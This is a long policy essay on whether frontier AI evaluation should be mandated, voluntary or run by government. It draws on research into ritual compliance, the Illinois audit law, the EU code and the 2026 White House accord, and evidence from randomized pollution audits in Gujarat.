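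The nonprofit Fathom wants verifiers to compete but all apply one public standard, with the government revoking the licence of any whose work does not hold up in practice. A developer would then gain little by replacing a strict verifier, because the next one would probably make the same demand. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

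The model can show how reliable such a system would have to be. Let *q* be the chance that a replacement also insists on the ten days, and assume that the developer would then agree to them. Replacing the first evaluator now costs $2 million plus *q* times $10 million. Giving in at once is cheaper only if *q* is above 80% and having no evaluator would cost more than $10 million. If rules on dismissal raised the cost of switching from $2 million to $6 million, the threshold for *q* would fall to 40%.

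## The view that mandated audits become ritual

Making evaluators hard to replace would achieve little if the law had them check the wrong thing. Even if nobody lies, critics of audit mandates expect *ritual compliance*, in which a company formally meets an audit requirement without changing the decisions the audit should affect. Sociologists and legal scholars developed this argument long before frontier AI by studying schools, hospitals and employers.

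### How a safeguard turns into a ritual

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written policies) from the work people do each day. They argued that organisations often adopt formal structure because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as the mark of a properly run organisation, whereas the usual explanation was that it coordinates the work. Having safety rules and a safety department keeps a company from looking negligent, earns it trust and gives it a defence if something goes wrong. In one of their examples, economic analyses help justify a company's plans to investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and after a failure managers can cite the analyses as proof that they were prudent.

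The structure that organisations are expected to adopt often fits their work badly, because the rules are general and the work varies. Organisations cope by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal structure without letting it govern the work. They keep goals vague, delegate to professionals and avoid data on results. Hospitals, for example, undertake to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates. Inspection could expose the gap between structure and work, so organisations minimise inspection or make it ceremonial. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often go along with this, because accepting credentials at face value is more stable than checking them. As a result, organisations in the same industry have similar formal structures but differ widely in practice.

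Decoupling is easiest where outsiders cannot judge the product. Meyer and Rowan note that customers and governments can inspect each car and prove it defective, but can't do this as easily with a high school graduate.

Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability, and argued that those demands are poorly matched to what audits can do. An auditor rarely has the time or expertise to check the work itself. The organisation therefore makes itself auditable by producing procedures, records and signatures, and the auditor checks these controls instead. An auditor who cannot tell whether a surgeon operated well can still confirm that the hospital reviews its surgeons every year. If those reviews don't change how surgeons operate, the auditor may approve a system that has no effect on patients.

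Courts can then turn the controls into the legal standard. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) calls this *legal endogeneity*, because the law takes its content from the practices of the companies it regulates. Her evidence comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but did not specify what structures employers should use to prevent it, so they created complaint procedures, anti-harassment policies and equal opportunity offices. Lawyers and personnel managers promoted these as protection against lawsuits. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, describes how the structures became symbols of compliance within organisations first, and how judges later adopted the same view.

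In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) measured how much this mattered in court by analysing 989 observations from federal discrimination opinions over the 35 years after the Act. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge treated its existence as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred but did not examine whether the structure worked.

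After controlling for other features of the case, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a fall of about 67% in the employee's odds of at least a partial win. For each structure that the judge examined and found adequate, the fall was about 70%. An employee who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of winning would have about 25% in the first situation and 23% in the second. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and approved, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved. By 1999 they were deferring in more than 35% of district court opinions.

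The study cannot rule out that some judges had already decided for the employer and cited the policy only to justify the decision. But the association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also persisted in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour.

Legal protection gives companies a motive to fake compliance systems. Many areas of US law reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show that it has an "effective" internal compliance system. Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies can easily mimic the signs of such a system and that courts and regulators struggle to tell a real one from an imitation, especially after the event. Federal sentencing guidelines stated that failing to prevent an offence did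 not by itself make a compliance programme ineffective. That is reasonable, since no programme catches everything, but it removes the most obvious test of whether a programme works.

A company that profits from misconduct can therefore gain protection without changing its conduct. Honest companies have to pay for much the same structures, because without them they would face harsh penalties when something eventually went wrong. Krawiec thinks that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations, and she does not claim that cooperative regulation always fails. But as more companies adopt a structure to gain protection, it looks even more like the mark of a responsible company, which is the starting point of Meyer and Rowan's account.

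### The same steps in frontier AI

In a later comment on Edelman's book, Krawiec identified three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. All three are present in frontier AI. The Illinois Act relies on ambiguous phrases such as "reasonably necessary" and "substantially complied", and law firms including Latham & Watkins and DLA Piper published guides to it more than a year before its audit duty begins.

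Outcomes are the hardest part to assess, because the most important one is the absence of a catastrophe, which reveals little about a company's practices. Suppose good safety work would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of a decade without one would be about 90% with the work and 82% without it, so a regulator could hardly tell from ten years without a catastrophe whether a company had done the work.

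Under the Illinois Act, audits would start to become ritual when the developer writes its framework, because it decides most of what the framework promises. Its lawyers will probably advise against any promise the company might break. A draft commitment to spend six weeks testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons could become a commitment to "conduct appropriate evaluations where warranted".

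An auditor then has to decide whether the developer kept this promise. It asks for evidence of appropriate evaluations and receives a summary of the tests with a manager's signature. Even if the auditor suspects that the tests were too easy, it can report, perhaps accurately, that the developer substantially complied.

The market has perhaps a dozen clients and no settled professional standards, so the auditor has good reason to reuse the checklist the following year. Developers will want to see it in advance so they can organise their records around it. Other auditors may copy it, because an auditor that follows common practice is easier to defend if it misses something. After a few years, the checklist could become the "generally accepted auditing standards" that the Act tells auditors to follow.

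Regulators and courts would then accept the template as the standard. An attorney general's office with few AI specialists might question only the reports that departed from the usual format. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might treat a clean report as proof that it did, much as judges treated employers' anti-harassment policies. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules. Frontier developers might hardly need to lobby for this, since much of the law's meaning would already come from documents they wrote.

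The EU code would interrupt this sequence at the audit stage because it requires external evaluators to test models, much as an inspector tests a car. AISI counted how often the Mythos preview completed the simulated attack, and no policy document from Anthropic could have changed that count. The risk of becoming ritual is therefore more serious for compliance audits than for model evaluations.

Model evaluations could still become ritual. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that there is little agreement about the key risks from AI or how they might arise. Developers and evaluators could settle on a standard set of tests that are convenient to run but provide little information about the dangers people care about. Similarly, the federal proposal's IVOs would need government approval for their methods in advance, so an IVO might keep to its approved plan even when a surprising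 result warranted a different test.

### Who has made this argument about AI

The problem is usually called "audit washing". *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) examines audits of algorithms that help companies and public agencies make decisions. Goodman and Trehu argue that audits will not make AI accountable while the word "audit" remains ambiguous and the standards inadequate. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*, their report warns that poor audits are at best meaningless and at worst deflect attention from harms or excuse them.

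The ambiguity has already caused confusion about the Illinois Act, which DLA Piper's guide wrongly describes as requiring audits of models. A customer who heard that a company had passed an audit under the Act might assume that an outsider had tested its models when none had.

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) surveyed the people and organisations that audit algorithms and reached a similar conclusion. Without clear practices and standards, they argue, outsiders can't easily verify a company's claim that its system was audited, and such claims may even worsen bias and harm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the field "muddled and imprecise".

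All of these works predate the laws of 2026. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, come closer to the concerns behind those laws because they also consider risks from future systems. They argue that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", and that external auditing is better but needs credible standards. They also argue that industry-led standards or audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

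Most of these critics want better audits rather than none. Farley and Lansang (2025) are more optimistic but ask for much the same things. They want governments to require AI audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight. Access to a developer is not enough on its own, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) indicates.

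The practical disagreement is whether a mandate can come before the standards. If legislators wait, the standards may never be written, because few people will pay to develop rules for audits that nobody has to buy. But if the mandate comes first, the first auditors and their clients will set the standards through their early reports. Edelman describes how professionals framed what civil rights law meant for employers and how symbolic structures then spread, which suggests that early habits can be hard to undo. A reasonable compromise is for a regulator to write minimum standards before the first audits, as the federal bill would require for frameworks. Illinois has until January 2028, but its Act does not direct any agency to write such standards.

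### Predictions

The idea of ritual compliance can explain almost any result after the fact, including a clean report or a critical report that changes nothing. It is only useful if its supporters commit to predictions before they see the reports.

| Prediction | Why ritual would produce it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all opinions are clean. | Developers promise only what they can easily do, and strict auditors lose clients. | Auditors report material breaches at several companies and keep their contracts. |
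| Findings concern process more than models. | Documents are easier to check than behaviour. | Reports reveal dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards that the developer had missed. |
| Reports use similar wording. | Auditors copy a format that regulators have accepted. | Reports differ where the companies' practices differ. |
| General audit firms win most of the work. | The work rewards experience with paperwork more than skill in testing models. | Specialist testers lead the audits or do much of the work. |
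| Evaluators run fewer unscripted tests. | Standard procedures take up staff and money, and are easier to defend. | Open-ended testing by outsiders grows alongside the audits. |
| No developer delays a release. | The report arrives too late or has no bearing on the decision. | A developer postpones or restricts a model because of a finding. |

Clean opinions by themselves would be weak evidence that audits had become ritual, because the companies might really have complied. Suppose that 12 developers each receive three annual reports, that breaches are independent, and that auditors catch every one. If each developer had a 5% chance of a material breach in any year, all 36 reports would be clean about 16% of the time. If the chance were 10%, they would all be clean only about 2% of the time. A perfect record should therefore worry people who already have reason to think that breaches are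 common. Stronger evidence would be an accident investigation that found a company had broken its framework in a year when its auditor found nothing wrong.

Reports can also share wording for good reasons. A common format would make it easier to compare companies' biological tests, which GovAI found hard to do. A clearer sign of ritual would be similar reports on companies with different practices. One developer might give testers six weeks with a model that has no safeguards, while another gives them four days with the safeguards on. If both reports simply call the testing "appropriate", readers can't tell that it differed.

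Some of these predictions will almost certainly come true under the Illinois Act because of its design. The auditor checks compliance, so its findings will mostly concern process, and an annual audit of past conduct is unlikely to delay a release. The same results would be much more damaging under the EU code, where outsiders are supposed to test models before they go on the market.

Who wins the audit contracts is also hard to interpret. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, says that government policy has already created a fast-developing business in AI audits. If general audit firms dominate that business in Illinois, the reason may not be that audits have become ritual. METR's funding policy, for example, would keep it from competing for the fees even if the audits were rigorous.

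The number of unscripted tests is probably the most important thing to watch. In an unscripted test, the evaluator decides what to try next based on what it has just found. METR's team did something similar at OpenAI when it pointed out gaps in the data. An auditor with a fixed checklist might have recorded only that it received the data. A developer with a clean audit might also find it easier to refuse the next request for open-ended access. The mandate would then have weakened outside scrutiny, rather than just wasting money on an empty report.

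Anyone who wants to test this prediction should start counting such projects before the audits begin. The other predictions can't be tested until the first reports come out. Until then, the best evidence comes from older audit laws for other technologies.

### The case for paperwork

Defenders of mandates can accept much of this and still argue that standard paperwork has value. Meyer and Rowan did not rule this out. They took no position on whether ceremonial organisations serve society well, and they noted that people who publicly commit to a structure also commit to "making things work out backstage".

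In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) argues that keeping an audit trail shapes the habits of the people who keep it. He concludes that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add value. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) presents this model as an answer to criticisms of his original thesis. Edelman's readers have similar doubts about her thesis. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' versions of the law are not always harmful. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective.

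One benefit of mandated audits is better records, because a developer that expects an audit has to keep its test results, approvals and old frameworks in order. Investigators can use these records after an accident, as METR's team used OpenAI's transcripts. But the records help only if they are specific, written at the time, and available to someone outside the company. In Illinois, even a thorough record might stay inside the company until a lawsuit.

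An audit can also give more influence to employees who already want more caution. A safety manager who asks for two more weeks of testing can warn colleagues that the auditor will notice if the company skips a test it promised. Whether employees use an outside check this way depends on their position. Silbey and a co-author studied safety practices at several sites and found that people saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, and that these views varied with their expertise, their authority and how continuous their relationship with the regulator was. A developer that changes auditors every year would leave little time for such a relationship to form.

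The manager also needs enough power to act on the warning. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that employers created equal opportunity offices but gave them no real authority to change discriminatory behaviour. The Illinois auditor has to check for this problem, and the finding may be one of the most useful parts of the audit report if the company doesn't redact it.

Paperwork can also expose a company to legal action, because a written promise gives the attorney general something to enforce. But evidence from employment law suggests that paperwork can just as easily protect the company. Employees did much worse when judges accepted a policy without examining it, and much better when judges examined one and found it inadequate. The argument for paperwork is therefore strongest where a regulator or judge has the skill, time and documents to question a clean report.

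A mandated audit is weakest where its paperwork replaces better scrutiny. Krawiec warns that when the law rewards companies for having compliance structures, they spend heavily on systems that may not work. A safety team that spends a month preparing documents for an auditor has a month less for testing, unless the company hires more people.

Whether an audit becomes ritual also depends on what the company has promised. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that employers brought more women and minorities into management when they were accountable for concrete goals, such as hiring and promotion targets with timetables. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. An equivalent promise in a frontier AI framework would be to give outside testers access to each flagship model, with its safeguards removed, for 20 business days before release. Even an auditor with no skill in testing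 models could check how many days the testers got. A promise of "appropriate" access would give the auditor no number to check.

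## The view that evaluation should stay voluntary or be done by government

Instead of requiring private audits by law, governments could let frontier developers keep inviting evaluators on agreed terms, or have a public authority test the models itself. People who favour voluntary evaluation fear that a mandate would write immature tests into law and make companies less open. Those who favour government testing think that private evaluators will be too weak however well legislators draft the law.

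### Why keep evaluation voluntary?

The science of evaluation is young, and the dangers change faster than a legislature can amend a law. For example, Illinois's audit law would probably not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened the same month the governor signed the law. Less than three months later, a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies mentioned models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.

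Voluntary cooperation may also give evaluators deeper access than a mandate would. OpenAI twice invited METR's team back to fill gaps in the data, though no law required it to. In Illinois, the attorney general will be able to use an auditor's report against an audited company, so the company's lawyers will have a reason to hand over only what is "reasonably necessary". It is plausible that the law will limit access in this way, but nobody can test this until the first audits take place.

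The immaturity of evaluation science is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute. It is a weaker argument against mandates than it seems, because a law can give evaluators access and let them choose the methods, as the EU code largely does. The argument about openness is harder to answer, because a law can compel a company to produce documents but can't make its engineers volunteer their concerns.

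The Trump administration is the most powerful defender of the voluntary approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies are less committed to this approach. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

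### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI, which all signed the EU code, are not among the six companies.

The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

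1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
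4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On paper, the external auditor has a harder job than an auditor in Illinois, because it would have to consider whether a company's tests catch anything as well as whether the company ran them. The accord also covers training, when the EU code does not require outside evaluators.

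The accord's commitments are not law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising the industry's self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The accord's text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will later become laws or regulations.

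The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement on the dates.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do | What remains open |
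|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor. | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when it must finish. |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety. | How much authority the team will have. |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls. | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover. |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls. | How strict the standards must be. |
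| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. | Whether the committee will have an audit report to read. |

Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, so the auditor may not know at first what it is auditing against. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging controls it had helped design. The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, it assesses whether controls work, which it could do in a single visit, but the December statement describes it as hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds continuous. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

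The Reuters story doesn't name an auditor for any of the six companies. Faisal (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline, and that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, has made the most detailed criticism of the auditing clause. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessment firm might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

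Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain business if companies adopted them. But the gap is real, and anyone can check it against the accord's text. Desai concedes that experience in assurance alone does not qualify a firm to judge every part of an AI system, and that costly assessments could shut out smaller developers.

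### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation is the best evidence that a willing company may offer more than a law would demand. Amodei committed Anthropic to it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 18 September 2026, the company named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner in a post titled *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will test models and their safeguards, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess whether models act as intended.

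The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model's training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to the people who make those decisions. METR's team at OpenAI could only ask for data and could not query the main model. Evaluators who are present during training could also raise a problem months before the launch, when it may be easier to fix.

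Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, probably more than double the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It is unclear how much of the money will pay for evaluating Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Until these exist, Faculty's position will depend on its agreement with Anthropic. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this as useful experience, but it also gives Accenture a commercial interest in the technology's success. Evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions, while those who visit for six days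 face little risk of this.

The programme still has some value despite these problems. If Faculty publishes a finding that embarrasses Anthropic and still keeps its access, the case for voluntary evaluation will be much stronger.

### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in a July 2026 essay. He wants a US-led standards body that would test frontier models with methods it could update as the technology changed. According to Rubio-Licht, CNN reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment.

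Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. If every AI developer had to be tested by a similar body, none could escape a demanding evaluator by hiring another. The body could also change its tests within weeks, without waiting for a legislature.

But federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Expulsion is a serious threat because it can end a broker's business. An AI standards body would have the power that makes FINRA effective only if developers could not leave it and go on releasing models. In that case, the proposal would amount to a mandate with an industry body as the evaluator.

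Elon Musk suggested a looser arrangement in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" would test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and incentive to find faults. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults and copy what they see, so companies would probably give them less access than they give METR. One advantage over American state laws and the accord is that this arrangement would at least try to include Chinese developers.

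Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center for Democracy and Technology's governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. Bogen also wants measurement standards, ways to notify the relevant outsiders of failed checks, a requirement to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". A standards body could establish most of these measures by agreement, but requiring companies to fix deficiencies takes someone who can punish them for refusing.

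### When a developer changes its mind

The main objection to voluntary evaluation is that a company can withdraw when outside scrutiny matters most. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, then announced its partnership with Accenture 17 days later. The company may have had good reasons for both decisions, but both times it chose who would examine its models.

The accord makes withdrawal somewhat more awkward, because journalists can ask each company in January to name its auditor. In the earlier bargaining model, this embarrassment makes having no evaluator somewhat worse for a company, but it does not make any particular evaluator harder to replace. A company could keep its promise on time by hiring a lenient firm for a narrow task, and do the same the following year.

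A voluntary pact also cannot bind companies that never sign it, so they keep the advantage of avoiding evaluation. Trump's signature adds political pressure, but only for as long as the administration wants to apply it.

### Why let the government do the testing?

One argument for government testing is that a private evaluator cannot order a company to hand over a model or keep it off the market. Laws give a private evaluator's findings force only through a public official, such as the Illinois attorney general or, under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce. An agency that tested models itself would not have to wait for a private firm to report a danger and then decide whether to believe the report.

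Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. Intelligence agencies know which hackers are active and which systems they attack, and officials can compare a model's advice on weapons with classified research. Government testers are publicly funded, so they don't have to please clients.

Another argument is democratic. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the public now relies on the discretion of a few executives, and that safety should not depend on who runs a company. She compares AI models to medicines, which American manufacturers must put through clinical trials under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration sets. Since the manufacturers conduct the trials themselves, the comparison supports government control of testing more clearly than testing by government.

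The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has none of the powers that this argument requires. The administration has renamed it from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works through voluntary agreements with developers and, as Hatheway notes, describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were renegotiated versions of deals from Joe Biden's presidency, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

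An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for giving national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the process gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

AISI also cannot compel access, as its difficulties in September showed, but it publishes more of its findings, even when they embarrass a major developer.

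### The unpublished American framework

Secrecy is the most obvious drawback of the American system. The June order called for a framework to show developers which models fall within the review and how the government would handle them. The administration finished the framework by its internal deadline of 1 August and previewed it to selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, citing three sources, reported that the White House did not plan to publish it.

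The framework is expected to let the government see a model up to 30 days before release, and to contain rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and untrustworthy insiders. Thirty days is slightly longer than the 20 business days the EU code suggests for most outside tests, but it is a maximum, so testers may get much less time. The order classifies the process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It was unclear in August which "trusted partners" would also get early access, and whether they would include foreign governments.

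Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry officials most. But that doesn't explain why the rules on timing, eligibility and access must also be secret. A company that doesn't know whether its model qualifies can't prepare for a review, and an outsider can't tell whether the government treated two companies the same way.

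Groups that disagree about mandates agree that the government should disclose its own rules. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations had asked the White House to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has called for mandatory audits, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included the R Street Institute, which published a coalition letter against New York's audit requirement.

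The letter also warns that secrecy could entrench the largest developers, since the administration has generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it.

### Independence from the White House

A government tester can be independent of the industry and still face political pressure. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026, published by PBS News). The story describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department and says the request raised concern about that independence.

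An informal reporting line would let political staff learn of an unwelcome finding before the centre had settled its conclusions, and it may leave few records, though it does not prove that anyone has altered a result. The administration is heavily invested in American dominance in AI, which gives it a reason to play down a danger in a popular American model. It could also be harsh on a company it dislikes. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and an adverse finding about Anthropic would be hard to trust if outsiders suspected that politics had shaped it.

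Private evaluators can come under pressure from the companies they examine, and government testers from ministers and presidents. Outsiders can detect either kind of pressure more easily when two bodies test the same model and publish their results separately. This is a good reason not to give a government centre a monopoly on testing, especially if its methods are classified.

### Powers without staff, and staff without powers

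Government evaluation also faces a shortage of staff. The European Commission has strong powers, but its evaluation unit is small and has far fewer technical staff than AISI, which lacks those powers. Governments compete with developers for the same specialists, and Hatheway cites figures showing that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The private sector also owns nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, so government evaluators may depend on companies for hardware too.

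A government could partly overcome this shortage by hiring private evaluators and letting them use its powers, as the Commission can under Article 92, but this helps only if the agency chooses to do it.

Hatheway would rather build a network of independent research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. The institutes would test models before and after deployment and publish their methods and results. She doubts that a review run by intelligence agencies and shaped by large technology companies would be any better than relying on executives. Her institutes would be better protected from commercial and political pressure than Faculty or CAISSI. But to test a model before its release, they would still need either the developer's consent or a law that gave them access.

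## Who chooses, pays and can replace the evaluator

The Illinois Act and the EU code both let a developer choose, pay and replace its evaluator. Supporters and critics of mandates disagree about whether such an evaluator will still report bad news, and the best evidence comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, though the rules were otherwise strict on paper. The state recertified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It could also decertify an auditor for false reports and close a plant that filed no report.

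Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if plants lost that power. Working with the state regulator, they took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The new system differed from the old one in four ways:

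1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced "back-checks". They measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
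4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, to compare reported pollution with real pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, many of the audit reports were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but back-checks found that 59% did. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the readings, so auditors had probably skipped many of them. They tended to report readings just below the limit, which looked compliant without looking too good.

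| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

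The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at comparison plants, a 28% cut according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

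Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because honest audits led plants to cut pollution only when they feared a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

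Gujarat's old audit system is a good example of ritual compliance. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers complained that the programme was useless because the regulator had never done anything with the reports. In 2010 the state's High Court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on them.

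The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, though it offers some clues. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate even at plants still under the old system if one of their other clients had recently had a back-check. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors could still win business by being lenient if plants chose them. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring also has a reason to make up the measurements.

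The results apply only partly to AI. A pollution reading has a right answer, but an AI evaluator often has to judge how much a result matters. METR or Apollo Research is unlikely to invent a test score, but METR has admitted that wanting to keep its access influenced how it drafted its report on OpenAI. A back-check would catch a false score more easily than softened wording. However, a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, so a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the tests on it.

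### Factory inspections and breast implants

Clothing and electronics brands often send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing firm, at nearly 6,000 suppliers. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

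This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because who paid was not randomized. The analysis compares audits of the same factory, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that better factories pay for their own audits. But it has no back-checks, so the true number of violations is unknown. The effect of payment also looks much smaller than in Gujarat, possibly because the brands relied on these reports whoever paid for them, while Gujarat's regulator mostly ignored the reports it received.

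Teams also reported about 0.14 more violations for each additional course their best-trained member had taken. At that rate, four or five courses would offset the drop in reported violations when the supplier pays. A law that protects an evaluator's independence but sets a low bar for competence could therefore lose much of the benefit of that independence.

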